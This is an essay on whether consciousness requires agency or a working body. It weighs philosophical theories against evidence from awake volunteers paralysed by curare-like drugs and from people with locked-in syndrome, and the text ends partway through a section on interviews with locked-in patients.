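# Can consciousness exist without agency or a working body? The evidence from people who cannot move, feel, see or speak

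## The question, and what a case would have to show

A creature is conscious if it has experience of some kind, whether a headache, a view of the sea or only a dull sense of being awake. The conscious creatures we know best also move about, sense their surroundings and keep a body alive, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how closely these abilities are tied to consciousness. Some hold that acting, or having a working body, is part of what consciousness is. Others think that consciousness merely occurs alongside these things in ordinary animals, and that it causes action.

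Many people who have lost movement, touch, sight, hearing or speech are plainly conscious, so their cases bear directly on this dispute. How much a case proves depends on what the person lost and on what a given theory says consciousness requires. It is easy to be vague about both, because "consciousness", "agency" and "embodiment" can each mean several things.

### Consciousness, agency and embodiment

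The most useful distinction between senses of "consciousness" comes from the philosopher Ned Block. Block (1995), *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access-consciousness, which is the availability of a mental state for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. The dispute about agency concerns experience. If "consciousness" meant access, its definition would already include a link to action, which would settle part of the question before anyone had looked at a patient. Not every author follows Block's usage. In a printed debate, O’Regan and Block (2012), *Discussion of J. Kevin O’Regan’s “Why Red Doesn’t Sound Like a Bell”*, the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan reserves "conscious" for a higher-order kind of access to one's experience and treats the "something it's like" as a separate matter.

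Being a conscious creature is also different from being in a particular conscious state, such as seeing red. A person blind from birth never sees red but is still a conscious creature. So a case may refute a theory about one sort of experience, such as vision, without refuting a theory about what makes a creature conscious at all. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2012) criticizes its opponents for studying conscious states and neglecting what makes a creature conscious, which it regards as harder to explain.

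Agency is the capacity to act for goals, and it has at least four senses. The simplest is bodily movement, such as closing a hand round a glass or turning the eyes toward a noise. Intention is being set on a goal, whether or not any movement follows. Someone who decides tonight to ring the dentist in the morning already has an intention, though they have not yet acted on it. Mental action is something a person does on purpose in the mind alone, such as adding 17 and 26 or imagining a tennis match when asked to. The philosophers Brian O'Shaughnessy and Matthew Soteriou have argued that mental actions help to make up wakeful consciousness, so this sense matters even for people who cannot move at all.

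The remaining sense of agency is self-maintenance, the work a living body does to stay alive, such as holding its temperature, regulating its blood sugar and mending its tissues. Some theorists think this is the sense that matters, though few people would call it agency in everyday speech. In *Locked-in syndrome*, a discussion of people who are awake and almost wholly paralysed, Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015) identify embodiment with "forms of agency that do not disappear with body paralysis".

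Being embodied can mean having senses that inform the brain about the world and the body's own condition, having limbs and muscles to move with, or simply being a living organism that keeps itself going. A person who is both deaf and blind has lost much of what the senses provide, and a person with a severed spinal cord has lost the use of limbs, but both still have living bodies. Thompson and Cosmelli combine the three meanings, using "body" for a self-sustaining system that controls its own sensing and moving, whatever it is made of, so a sufficiently elaborate machine could count as one.

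### Theories that build action or the body into consciousness

According to the sensorimotor theory that O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë set out in 2001, to perceive is to use practical knowledge of how sensation changes with movement. Noë (2006) writes in *Précis of Action in Perception* that "perceiving is a way of acting", and his model is a blind person tapping around a cluttered room. O'Regan extends the idea to colour, arguing that an experience is one of red because of laws about how the incoming light changes as the eyes, or the red things, move.

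Enactivism is the broader view that mind is the activity of a living, self-maintaining body making sense of its surroundings. Thompson and Cosmelli, who hold this view, describe consciousness as a process by which a body regulates its own life while interacting with its environment. They argue that the smallest biological system that could be conscious is a whole organism, of which the brain is only a part.

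The neurologist Antonio Damasio, the best-known proponent of theories based on bodily regulation, holds that the nervous system continually maps the state of the body to regulate it, and that a minimal feeling of self arises from this mapping. In such theories, limbs matter less than the signals that pass between the brain and the heart, gut and blood.

### Causes and constituents

Everyone in the dispute agrees that movement affects experience. Turning the eyes, for example, changes what a person sees. They disagree about whether movement is a constituent of experience or a causal condition for it. A constituent is part of what a thing is, so the thing cannot exist without it. A causal condition produces or sustains a thing without being part of it. For example, bricks are constituents of a wall, while the bricklayer is a cause of the wall, which can stand after he leaves.

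The philosopher Jesse Prinz illustrates the difference in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006), a review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*. Noë had cited a laboratory finding that an image disappears from view if it moves exactly with the eye, and so always falls on the same spot of the retina. He took this to suggest that perception requires movement. Prinz answers that people do see the image at first and lose it only after a time, and that the finding would in any case show only that movement influences vision. A lamp with a motion sensor lights when, and only when, something moves, but its light does not consist of movement.

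The lamp's light depends strictly on movement, but no record of when the lamp lit and when something moved, however long, could show whether movement was part of the light. To find out, one would wire the bulb straight to its power supply. If it then shone in a still room, movement would be a cause of the light that the bulb can do without. Injury, disease and certain drugs sometimes do something comparable to people, by taking away movement or sensation while leaving the brain working.

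Block had used the distinction against Noë in 2005, in a passage that Thompson and Cosmelli quote. He asked what belongs to the "minimal constitutive supervenience base" of a perceptual experience, meaning the smallest condition that guarantees the experience. As Block reads him, Noë includes the skilled and active body in that condition, whereas Block includes nothing outside the brain. Block thinks bodily skill and movement help cause the right brain state, but the experience would also occur if the same state came about in some other way.

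Block made the same argument on a narrower point in his debate with O'Regan. People typically move their eyes when they picture a scene, and deliberate eye movements can disturb the mental image. Some sensorimotor theorists had taken this as support for their account of imagery. Block replied that the link was only causal, and added that visual imagery survives the loss of the eyes and of motor cortex, the brain region most directly involved in commanding movement.

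Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa generalized the complaint in their book *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They argued that theorists of the embodied mind observe that some mental process is causally coupled to the body or the world, and conclude that the body or the world is part of the process. As the lamp example shows, that conclusion needs a further premise. They also disputed the cases Noë calls "experiential blindness", in which a person supposedly has no sensory damage but fails to see because they lack sensorimotor skill. Adams and Aizawa replied that these people simply have a sensory deficit. In *Experiential blindness revisited*, Gangopadhyay (2010) concedes that such objections expose limits in Noë's theory, but maintains that genuine cases exist and that the interdependence of perception and action explains them best. Even if she is right about the cases, this interdependence does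 not by itself show that one is part of the other.

Thompson and Cosmelli think Block has misread the view he attacks. They say Noë and other enactivists are proposing a way to explain perception, not listing its metaphysical parts. If perceiving is a relationship between an animal and its world, an explanation confined to the brain leaves out half of it. They answer the lamp comparison with one about a stomach. A stomach on a laboratory bench that went through the same internal states as one in a body would not be digesting anything, and they argue that a disembodied brain would likewise not be experiencing anything.

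The comparison works if experience is like digestion, which by its nature involves something outside the organ. Prinz's comparison works if experience is like light, which a bulb gives off however the current reaches it. Since the dispute is over which of these experience resembles, neither comparison can count as evidence, but a patient's case might.

### The argument in steps

The argument that such patients support is short. Let X stand for one of the capacities above, say bodily movement.

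1. If X were a constituent of consciousness, nobody who lacked X would be conscious.
2. Some people who lack X are conscious.
3. So X is not a constituent of consciousness.

Anyone who accepts the two premises must accept the conclusion. But the premises are questionable, and people read too much into the conclusion.

Line 1 follows from the definition of a constituent if the claim is about consciousness in general. Wood is a constituent of many tables, but some tables contain no wood. Similarly, movement could be part of one person's experience of seeing on one occasion without being part of what consciousness is. The argument doesn't apply to a claim that local, but it does apply to Noë's, because he writes that to perceive "you must be in possession of sensorimotor bodily skill". Prinz wonders whether that "must" covers only human beings or any naturally evolved creature. A single human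 being who perceived without the skill would refute either version.

A patient who lost X but stayed conscious would show that X is not a constituent of consciousness, but no number of patients could show that it is one. Even if everyone who lost X also lost consciousness, X might be only a cause that has to keep operating for consciousness to continue. A single case cannot strictly refute theorists who follow Thompson and Cosmelli in offering an explanation of consciousness instead of a list of its parts. But if they explain experience in terms of movement, they still have to account for a person who has experience and does not move.

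### Five gaps

Between a striking case and the conclusion in line 3, or anything stronger, there are five places where the inference can fail.

The most common difficulty is that the person may keep a remnant of X, because most losses are partial and theorists differ over what X is. In O'Regan and Block, Block lists three things that sensorimotor theorists have at various times treated as central to experience: moving, being poised to move, and knowing what one would sense if one moved. Moving is the only one that paralysis clearly removes. O'Regan rejects all three formulations and says the brain is "tuned" to the laws that connect movement with sensation, and an injury is even less likely to remove that tuning. Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, quotes Noë as saying that neither he nor O'Regan thinks action is necessary for experience, and that what matters is implicit knowledge of the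 effects of movement. Aizawa finds other passages in which Noë does seem to require movement. He also points out that Noë wrongly equated paralysis with quadriplegia. People with quadriplegia can ordinarily still move their eyes and faces, whereas a drug that blocks every voluntary muscle prevents those movements too.

No clinical case can test the claim that consciousness requires self-maintenance, because every living patient's body still maintains itself, even if it needs a ventilator or feeding tube to do so.

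An adult who becomes paralysed at forty has had four decades of moving and may still be drawing on them. O'Regan relies on this kind of history when he allows that someone could imagine the softness of a sponge vividly enough to feel it, but only if they have already learned how sponges behave when squeezed. Past movement of this kind seems to be like the bricklayer, a cause that is no longer acting, and saying so comes close to conceding Block's point. Kyselo and Di Paolo, who want the body to have a present role, object that sensorimotor accounts of paralysed people may leave it only a historical one.

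Another reply is that a person's history can partly constitute their present experience. *5. Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness* imagines two duplicates, Eva and Eva\*, whose brains make identical predictions. Eva is back home in Poland, while Eva\* is in culture shock after moving to Vancouver, and the essay attributes the difference in their present experience to cultural practice. Opponents answer that practice and history are only background causes of what happens in the head. The example cannot settle the dispute because it assumes that the duplicates' experiences differ, which these opponents would deny. It does show that the most useful real cases would be people who never had X at all.

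A third weakness concerns how we know that line 2 is true. We learn that other people are conscious mostly from what they do. They speak, press a button, blink when asked, or follow an instruction that changes their brain activity. In Block's distinction between experience and access, these are all signs of access, but the argument requires evidence of experience. Relying on these signs also means that the medical literature describes patients as conscious only if they could act in some way. A person who was conscious but could do nothing, even in the mind, would give no sign at the time, and doctors would probably record that person as unconscious.

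Evidence of consciousness requires action, so the best evidence about a period when someone could not act is a report they give after recovering. Someone who could do nothing for an hour can describe that hour later, when they are able to act again. Such reports rely on memory, and people who never recover cannot give them. The need for action to provide evidence does not show that consciousness itself requires action.

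Evidence that consciousness survives the loss of each capacity alone does not show that it could survive the loss of all of them at once. People can live without the left kidney or without the right one, but it does not follow that anyone could live without both. Prinz's evidence has the same limit. He notes that perception survives spinal cord injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles, wasting of motor cortex in Lou Gehrig's disease, and damage to regions of the parietal and frontal lobes that help control action. Each of these removes something different and leaves the rest in place. A theorist could accept the whole list and still hold that consciousness requires some form of action, though no particular one.

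To rule that out, one would have to remove everything at once. Philosophers usually imagine this as a brain kept alive in a vat and fed the right signals. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that a vat good enough to keep a brain working normally would have to regulate itself, sense and move, and would therefore be a body. They conclude, borrowing a term from the philosopher Susan Hurley, that one cannot "unplug" the brain from the body while holding the brain constant. Patients are only partly unplugged, so even many such cases cannot show what would happen if everything were removed.

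The last gap comes after line 3. If the argument succeeds, it shows that movement is not a constituent of consciousness. It does not support the further conclusion, which many people would like to draw, that movement is an effect of consciousness. Movement might instead be one of several causes of consciousness, each sufficient on its own. The brain might produce the two separately. Or consciousness might lead to movement in some cases and follow from it in others.

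Prinz argues that even if two perfumes, or two bowls of tepid water, did produce different responses, Noë would still have to show that the responses help make up the difference in sensation and are not consequences of it. Anyone who makes the opposite claim has the same burden. Prinz himself argues for a direction in the case of phantom limb pain, which a person feels in an arm that surgeons have removed. Hurley and Noë proposed that the pain seems to be in the arm because of how the person is disposed to move. Prinz suspects that people direct their movements at the missing arm because the pain seems to be there. He adds that amputees trained to stroke their faces instead still feel the pain in the arm. He cites no trial for this, but it is the right sort of test. Evidence for an effect has to come from changing the movement to see whether the experience changes, and from changing the experience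 to see whether the movement changes.

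## Awake volunteers fully paralysed by drugs

Some drugs paralyse every voluntary muscle but have almost no effect on the brain. Volunteers on a ventilator can take such a drug while awake and describe the experience once they recover. This is the closest anyone has come to removing a person's bodily movement while leaving everything else intact. Agency here first means bodily movement, but trying to move becomes just as important when defenders of action-based theories reply.

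### Thinking without muscles

The American psychologist John B. Watson, who founded behaviourism, wanted psychology to study only behaviour, which made thought difficult to account for. In the 1910s he proposed that thinking is itself small-scale behaviour, mostly silent speech made with tiny movements of the larynx and tongue. Around 1930 the physiologist Edmund Jacobson found some experimental support for this motor theory of thought. He put electrodes on people's arms and detected faint electrical activity in the muscles when they imagined bending the arm. His subjects also reported that they could not imagine the movement while keeping the arm fully relaxed.

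As with Prinz's motion-sensitive lamp, this kind of correlation doesn't show whether the muscles are part of thinking or only become active alongside it. To find out, someone would have to paralyse the muscles and see whether thinking stopped too.

Curare, a South American arrow poison, can paralyse people while they stay awake. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing acetylcholine, a chemical that attaches to receptors on the muscle. Curare blocks those receptors, so the muscle stays slack even when the nerve fires. Doctors had long known of this block when Stoelting, Graf and Vietra described a variant of the drug in *Dimethyl Ether of d-Tubocurarine Iodide as an Adjunct to Anesthesia*. Curare also paralyses the breathing muscles, which is how it kills. The heart keeps beating, and the nerves that carry sight, sound, touch and pain to the brain keep working. In unanaesthetized rats,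 rabbits and cats, even fifty times the paralysing dose does not change the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

None of this is obvious to someone watching. The surgeon Benjamin Brodie, whose experiments are reprinted in the Wood Library-Museum's *Curare*, gave the poison to guinea pigs and concluded in 1811 that it evidently acted on the brain. The next year he described a poisoned cat that he had kept alive by inflating its lungs. After forty minutes its pupils responded to light and tears had gathered in its eyes, but he recorded it as "perfectly motionless and insensible". He had no way of checking whether the cat was insensible, and seems to have inferred it from the stillness.

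In the 1940s, doctors were starting to use purified curare to relax patients' muscles during surgery. Some wrongly believed that the drug was also a sedative and gave it with only a local anaesthetic or none at all, according to *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, an episode of the medical podcast The Curious Clinicians. Scott Smith, an anaesthetist who was uneasy about this, had his colleagues paralyse him while he was awake.

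At 2.11 pm on 10 January 1946, they began giving Smith 200 units of d-tubocurarine, the purified extract, over fifteen minutes. He had agreed to talk for as long as he could and then answer questions by contracting whichever muscles still worked. He felt a little dizzy but wide awake. By 2.20 he could no longer speak, though he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2.26 he was still answering correctly. He could feel pain, but he could not open his eyes, and when his colleagues lifted the lids he saw double. A further dose took away his remaining movements over the next twenty minutes. At 2.45 the team put a tube into his windpipe, and six minutes later they gave him the first dose of an antidote.

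During the last stage Smith could not signal, so he had to remember what was happening and report it after he recovered. He and his colleagues published the results in 1947 and concluded that the drug had affected neither his memory nor his thinking. In an interview thirty years later he recalled the minutes before the tube went in, when he felt he was drowning and would "give anything to be able to take one deep breath".

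Smith reported that he went on thinking while his larynx, tongue and limbs could not move. If he was right, the motor theory of thought is false. He was the only subject and had expected this result, but researchers have since repeated the experiment on others, with curare and other drugs, and found the same thing.

### Reports during paralysis and after it

Smith stopped signalling before he was completely paralysed, so his signals could not show whether he was conscious during complete paralysis. Later experimenters partly solved this problem by inflating a blood-pressure cuff on one arm before giving the drug, which keeps the drug out of the forearm so that the hand still works. In a study of this kind published by Peter Schuller and colleagues in 2015, ten anaesthesia staff answered questions with hand signals while the rest of their bodies were paralysed. Someone who can signal with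 one hand is not completely paralysed. The evidence therefore combines testimony given at the time by people who could move a hand with the memories of people who could not move at all, and each makes up for some of the other's weakness.

*Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) describes what those ten people felt, and the newsletter article *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* quotes some of their remarks. Each volunteer received two drugs in turn. Succinylcholine produced "a profound heaviness throughout the body", whereas rocuronium felt like lying comfortably at rest. Both drugs made movement impossible, so paralysis alone cannot explain the heaviness. It may have occurred because succinylcholine makes muscles twitch before they go slack. Many of the volunteers were anxious, and one thought he or she was about to die,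 even though all of them gave these drugs to patients in their work.

Schuller's volunteers also wore monitors that anaesthetists use to judge how deeply a patient is unconscious. The monitor turns the EEG into a number from 0 to 100, and a reading below 60 is the usual target for general anaesthesia. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* describes a 2003 study in which three researchers had themselves paralysed. Their readings fell from 96 or 97 to lows of between 9 and 64, although they were awake throughout. Schuller's group found a smaller drop, to a median of 66 with one drug and 73 with the other. The underlying EEG had not changed, except that it had lost the electrical traces of muscle activity and eye movements. Experts dispute how far the monitor's formula relies on those traces. But an anaesthetist who trusted a reading of 9 would have judged an awake person to be unconscious, repeating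 Brodie's mistake.

Some surgical patients provide the same evidence when they accidentally wake while paralysed. The Royal College of Anaesthetists reported that 93 per cent of patients in its collected reports of accidental awareness had received a muscle blocker, though only 46 per cent of general anaesthetics include one. Paralysed patients cannot alert anyone when they wake, as patients who can move probably would. Patients who wake accidentally have no theory to confirm and do not expect to be awake, so their accounts are not open to the same suspicion of bias as those of researchers who experiment on themselves.

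### Air hunger and effort

Even if thinking does not need muscles, some feelings might depend on them. Many physiologists believed that people feel short of breath because their breathing muscles are contracting, and pointed out that volunteers under curare could tolerate a very long pause in their breathing.

Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, tested this on four unsedated volunteers. A ventilator gave each volunteer breaths of a fixed size at a fixed rate, while the experimenters secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas. The volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds, so they must have kept some means of signalling. When the carbon dioxide pressure at the end of a breath was around 35 torr, they felt little or no air hunger. At around 44 torr all four rated it as severe, as they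 had at nearly the same level before the paralysis. Afterwards they said that paralysis had not changed the nature of the sensation.

The experiment varied muscle activity and carbon dioxide separately, and air hunger followed the carbon dioxide level. Contraction of the breathing muscles is therefore neither part of the feeling nor needed to cause it. But the volunteers called the sensation an "urge to breathe", and their brains were presumably still sending commands to breathe. The findings of Banzett's group are therefore compatible with the view that the feeling consists in the command rather than the movement.

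Trying to move raises the same issue. In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, a paper about what trying feels like, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2015) compares two experiments on it. In 1993 the physiologist Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves with atracurium and tried to move their limbs. All of them felt strong effort, as if pushing against an immense weight, and struggled to keep it steady for more than a few seconds. They also had illusions of movement in the wrong direction. When they tried to bend their fingers, the fingers seemed to straighten slightly, and trying harder brought the illusion back. Gandevia's group suspected that the drug had left some of the sense organs inside the muscles working. When they cut off the blood supply to silence these as well, the illusions stopped but the sense of trying remained.

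Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett got a less vivid result from four volunteers paralysed with another blocker, vecuronium. The volunteers tried to breathe in as hard as they could against a closed airway and to bend a thumb with all their strength. All were certain that they had tried, but in long interviews afterwards they could not identify any feeling of force or effort in the muscles. One described the attempt as "mental effort" and added, "I know my brain tried."

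It is unclear why Gandevia's group felt so much more than Lansing and Banzett's. More sensation may have been getting through from their muscles, or they may have described the same experience differently. In either case, people who cannot move can still be aware of trying to. Shepherd argues that this awareness cannot come from the brain comparing a predicted movement with the movement it senses, because there was no movement to sense. He thinks the brain activity behind the experience of trying is the same activity that constitutes trying. If so, the volunteers were really trying and did not just feel as if they were. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, a proof-of-principle study by researchers in the Netherlands, looked for signs of such attempts in the brain's electrical activity in four awake volunteers.

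### The sensorimotor theory of vision

The sensorimotor theory is subtler than Watson's, and paralysis is a less direct test of it. O'Regan and Noë define seeing as an activity, and reject the idea that the brain builds an inner picture or model of the scene. In their account, a creature sees by exploring its surroundings in ways "mediated by knowledge of the relevant sensorimotor contingencies". These contingencies are the regular ways in which sensation changes with movement. When someone turns their eyes to the right, everything in view shifts to the left, and as they walk towards a door, it takes up more of the view. Closing their eyes makes the door disappear but has no effect on sounds, while turning their head alters what reaches each ear. O'Regan and Noë hold that such differences are why seeing is a different experience from hearing.

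Noë uses the same idea to explain why objects look solid and seem to keep their shape. People can see that a penny is round even when it appears as an ellipse from an angle, because they know how its outline would change if they moved around it. Similarly, the far side of a tomato seems to be present because they know which movements would bring it into view.

Such a theory's predictions about paralysis depend on how closely it ties sensation to movement. Prinz argues that the knowledge Noë appeals to cannot simply take the form "if I make this movement, I will have that sensation", because the sensation would then be separate from the movement. To get the closer connection he wants, Noë would have to say that a sensation consists in a range of possible movements. It would follow that a person with healthy eyes would stop having visual experiences if something shut down the mechanisms of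 action.

Two bodies of research on vision seem to support the theory. The first shows that an image held still on the retina fades. Prinz suggests that it fades because the visual system ignores whatever moves with the eye, so that we don't mistake the eye's own blood vessels and specks of dust for objects outside. He adds that vision also stops during a blink, but this doesn't show that eyelid movements are part of seeing.

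The other research concerns lenses that swap left and right. People who put them on reach the wrong way and bump into things, but with practice they get about normally. Noë thinks they are experientially blind at first, because their sensorimotor knowledge no longer fits what they sense, and that their vision corrects itself as they acquire new knowledge. Prinz denies both claims. Wearers never say they are blind, and while they stand still they see a clear scene the wrong way round. If they throw something in the wrong direction, they see the miss and correct the next throw. They do see distortions when they move, which Prinz explains by supposing that the brain constantly pictures what will come next and that the lenses make these predictions wrong.

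Prinz thinks that wearers recover by learning to reach left for a thing that still looks as if it is on the right. He compares this with combing one's hair in a mirror, which becomes effortless after years of practice even though the reflection still looks as though it is in front of one's face. The wearers' own reports are unclear. But brain studies of people adapting to prisms have found the important changes in the cerebellum and parietal cortex, which are associated with the body, and not in visual cortex. This fits Prinz's account better than Noë's. Even if the wearers' vision did change, new habits of movement might have caused the change without being part of vision. Similarly, seeing a speaker's lips can change which sound a listener hears, although seeing is not part of hearing.

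### Seeing with paralysed eyes

If Noë's theory required actual eye movement, people whose eyes could not move should see nothing. In 1976, John Stevens and colleagues studied vision during paralysis, with some of the researchers as subjects. In a message to a mailing list of vision scientists, *Highly cited publications on vision in which authors were also subjects?*, Agaoglu (2020) recalls that three of the researchers underwent total paralysis while awake. However, the published descriptions of vision under full paralysis seem to be based on one person, who continued to see. When he tried to shift his gaze in a well-lit room, the scene seemed to be in a new place without having moved there, and he was not sure that this change was visual.

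*Visual experiences during paralysis* (Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011) describes six people whom the team had paralysed mainly to learn how much muscle activity contaminates the EEG. (The same group had reported in 2008 that thinking activates muscles in such recordings, so Jacobson's basic observation has held up better than the theory he used it to support.) After the main experiment, while the volunteers were still paralysed, the investigators lifted their eyelids with a soft probe and asked them to try to move their eyes. Electrodes confirmed that the eyes stayed still.

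Once their eyelids were raised, all six had vision that seemed normal. In a lit room, the investigators asked them to look back and forth between two people standing to the left and right. For four of them, the face they tried to look at seemed to become as clear as if they were looking straight at it. One saw the whole room move in the direction of the attempted glance, and the sixth noticed neither effect. In the dark, with only a tiny lamp about a metre away, four saw the light move the way they were trying to look. Three could control this easily enough to draw circles and triangles with the light, but found a signature too difficult.

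The clarity of the faces was at least partly an illusion. When the investigators showed one volunteer an unfamiliar sentence, he could read only a few words in the middle, so his vision away from the centre was no sharper than usual.

Whitham and colleagues explain the light's apparent movement by supposing that when the brain commands an eye movement, it also sends a copy of the command to the systems that locate objects. In a lit room the unmoving scene outweighs this copy, but in the dark there is little to contradict it. They recognize that O'Regan and Noë could explain the same result without any copied command or inner model. A practised perceiver expects a stationary light to shift left in view when the eyes turn right. If the light stays in the centre during an attempt to look right, that expectation implies that the light has moved right too. On both explanations, trying to move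 the eyes changed what people saw, but they could still see perfectly well while their eyes were motionless.

Only one of the six volunteers noticed the scene fading, and only partially, even though their eyes were still and stabilized images normally fade. Whitham's group points out that the volunteers' heads were not clamped and that neither the faces nor the hand-held lamp can have been perfectly still. So the experiment shows that people can go on seeing without shifting the image on the retina themselves, but not that they can do so when the image never shifts. This supports Prinz, who complains that Noë often fails to distinguish the movement of an object from the movement of the person looking at it.

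The volunteers described all this in interviews after the paralysis had worn off, and the team had sedated them during the recovery. It seems very unlikely that they were unconscious at the time and formed false memories on waking, because they had carried out particular tasks on spoken instructions and could say afterwards how each had gone, and the investigators had not told them what earlier volunteers experienced. Their memories are less reliable on finer points, such as how sharp a face looked or how smoothly the light moved, and may also have made the whole experience seem milder than it was. These volunteers remembered feeling relaxed and curious, and Whitham and colleagues conclude that planned paralysis with good ventilation is pleasant, though some of Schuller's anaesthetists, who had also planned their paralysis, would disagree.

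### Aizawa's argument and the replies to it

Nobody in this debate thinks that perception needs no body at all. Aizawa (2006), in *Understanding the embodiment of perception*, begins by granting that a wholly disembodied creature would have no means of turning light or sound into signals that could give rise to experience. He asks whether perception is embodied in any deeper way, and paralysis is one of his main reasons for doubting Noë's answer. In later work he has directed the argument at the claim that perceiving is bodily action:

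1. If perceiving were bodily action, a person who could not act with any part of the body could not perceive.
2. People under complete neuromuscular block cannot act with any part of the body, and they see, hear and feel.
3. So perceiving is not bodily action.

The experiments above support the second premise about as well as human testimony can. Aizawa thinks enactivists have underestimated this challenge, as Noë did when he equated paralysis with quadriplegia.

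Defenders of the sensorimotor theory can answer that perception requires knowledge of how movement changes sensation, not movement itself, and that paralysis leaves this knowledge intact. O'Regan and Noë included such knowledge in their original definition of seeing, so the answer was not invented to escape Aizawa's objection. But they also defined seeing as an activity of exploring, and defenders who answer this way abandon that part of the definition, along with Noë's statement that perceiving is a way of acting.

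It also removes some of their evidence. A person watching a stabilized image fade has lost no sensorimotor knowledge, so if this knowledge is what seeing requires, the fading doesn't support the theory. The inverting lenses would still be relevant, because the wearer's knowledge does fail to match the world, but Prinz disputes that evidence most strongly. Knowledge of movement could also be stored in the brain of someone whose muscles never work again. The body would then matter as the source of that knowledge, which Block could accept.

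The volunteers' perception did not start and stop with their attempts to move. This counts against another reply, that they were still acting because they were still trying to move. Gandevia's and Lansing's subjects did try, and if Shepherd is right, their attempts were as real as anyone's. But Whitham's volunteers saw normally as soon as their eyes were open, before they were asked to look left and right. Banzett's volunteers felt short of air when the gas changed, though nobody had asked them to try anything.

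A defender of the view that consciousness needs agency could say that people are always trying to do something, even if only to attend to one thing and not another. This is quite plausible, since Whitham's volunteers shifted their attention at will, and steering a point of light round a spiral is ordinarily considered an action, even if it happens only in the mind. None of the experiments removed this kind of agency, so they can't show that consciousness would survive without it. But a defender who relies on this reply is no longer claiming that consciousness needs movement, or even signals from moving muscles, because this kind of agency could happen entirely inside the brain.

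The experiments do support a more modest position. In *Experiential blindness revisited*, Gangopadhyay holds that the continuing interplay of sensing and moving constrains what people perceive. The wandering light is a good example, since where the volunteers saw it depended partly on what they tried to do.

The short duration of the paralysis also limits what these studies can show. Whitham's volunteers had been paralysed for about twenty minutes when they tried to move their eyes, after a lifetime of looking around. If perceptual skill depends on regular use, it is unlikely to have decayed so soon. Testing whether it decays at all would require studying people who have been almost unable to move for years, as many people with locked-in syndrome have.

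## People with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. Some have lived this way for thirty years or more, long enough to show whether perception and thought deteriorate without movement. Whether they might also lose the ability to intend anything becomes a serious question only in the rarest form of the syndrome, when even the eyes stop moving.

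### What is cut and what survives

The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. Nearly every command from the brain to the muscles passes through the front of the pons, in one bundle of nerve fibres for the limbs and trunk and another for the face, tongue and throat. A stroke that destroys this area on both sides leaves the person unable to walk, speak or smile. Maciejewicz (2022) explains in *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome* that the fibres for blinking and for moving the eyes up and down run further back, so they tend to escape damage. The person usually loses side-to-side eye movement because the stroke also damages the nerve that turns the eye outward.

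The reticular formation, a network of cells that keeps the brain awake, lies towards the back of the brainstem, and the person stays alert only if the stroke spares it. Signals from the eyes don't pass through the pons, and those from the ears and skin mostly pass behind the damage, so people with the syndrome can usually see and hear, and many can feel touch.

The syndrome can also develop gradually, at the end of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease. In ALS, the nerve cells that drive the muscles die, and paralysis spreads until the person needs a ventilator to breathe. The eye muscles are usually among the last to fail. If they fail too, the person cannot communicate at all. According to *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024), this prevents anyone from detecting consciousness.

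Doctors classify the syndrome by how much movement remains. *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?* (van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. In the classic form, the person can move only their eyes. In the incomplete form, they can also move something else, perhaps a finger or the head. In the complete or total form, they cannot make any voluntary movement.

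Many people who have a brainstem stroke begin in a coma and may wake without anyone noticing. Doctors look for signs such as a limb pulling away from something painful, which a locked-in patient cannot produce, so Maciejewicz recommends asking the patient to wink or look up. In 2018, Audrey Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues published the case of a patient who had been conscious for twenty years while doctors thought the patient was unresponsive.

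### A book written with one eyelid

Marta Prieto and Vidal (2018), in *Phenomenology of the Locked-In Syndrome*, complain that nobody has systematically studied what the condition is like for those who have it. They consider first-person narratives the most important source. The most famous is by Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, who had a brainstem stroke in December 1995, at 43. When he came out of a coma some weeks later, he could blink his left eye and move his head a little. Doctors sewed his right eye shut to keep it from drying out.

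Bauby dictated his book to Claude Mendibil, who was sent by his publisher. She read aloud an alphabet ordered by how often each letter occurs in French, beginning E, S, A, R, I, N. He blinked when she reached the letter he wanted, and she wrote it down and started again. *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* came out in France in March 1997, a few days before he died.

The timing of Bauby's blinks is better evidence of consciousness than the blinks themselves, since unconscious people blink too. Someone blinking at random would pick the right letter about once in 26 tries, and would spell a particular five-letter word about once in twelve million. A helper who guesses the ends of words might replace the writer's words with her own, but Bauby could reject a wrong guess, and his chapters are full of memories that his helper, Mendibil, did not share.

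Bauby explains in the prologue to his book that he prepared each passage before the woman taking his dictation arrived. He edited every sentence in his head, deleting a word here and adding an adjective there, and memorized the text. He therefore did most of the writing without moving, and needed his eyelid only to dictate the result. The book is strong evidence against any theory that conscious thought requires a moving body. But composing a paragraph is a mental action, so the book does not show that someone could be conscious without performing any mental actions.

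Other patients use faster versions of his method. *Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use* describes a 46-year-old Italian woman who had been locked in for seven years. Her partner sorts the letters into four groups and reads out the groups first, so she doesn't have to wait through the whole alphabet. She looks up to accept a suggestion and down to reject it.

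### Decades with little movement

Van Balen's group interviewed eight people, seven with the incomplete form and one who had recovered. The group sent them written questions, and each person typed answers at their own pace with an eye-tracker, a switch or whatever else they could use. Each interview took 23 to 79 days. One man's stroke had happened thirty to forty years earlier, and another's twenty to thirty years earlier.

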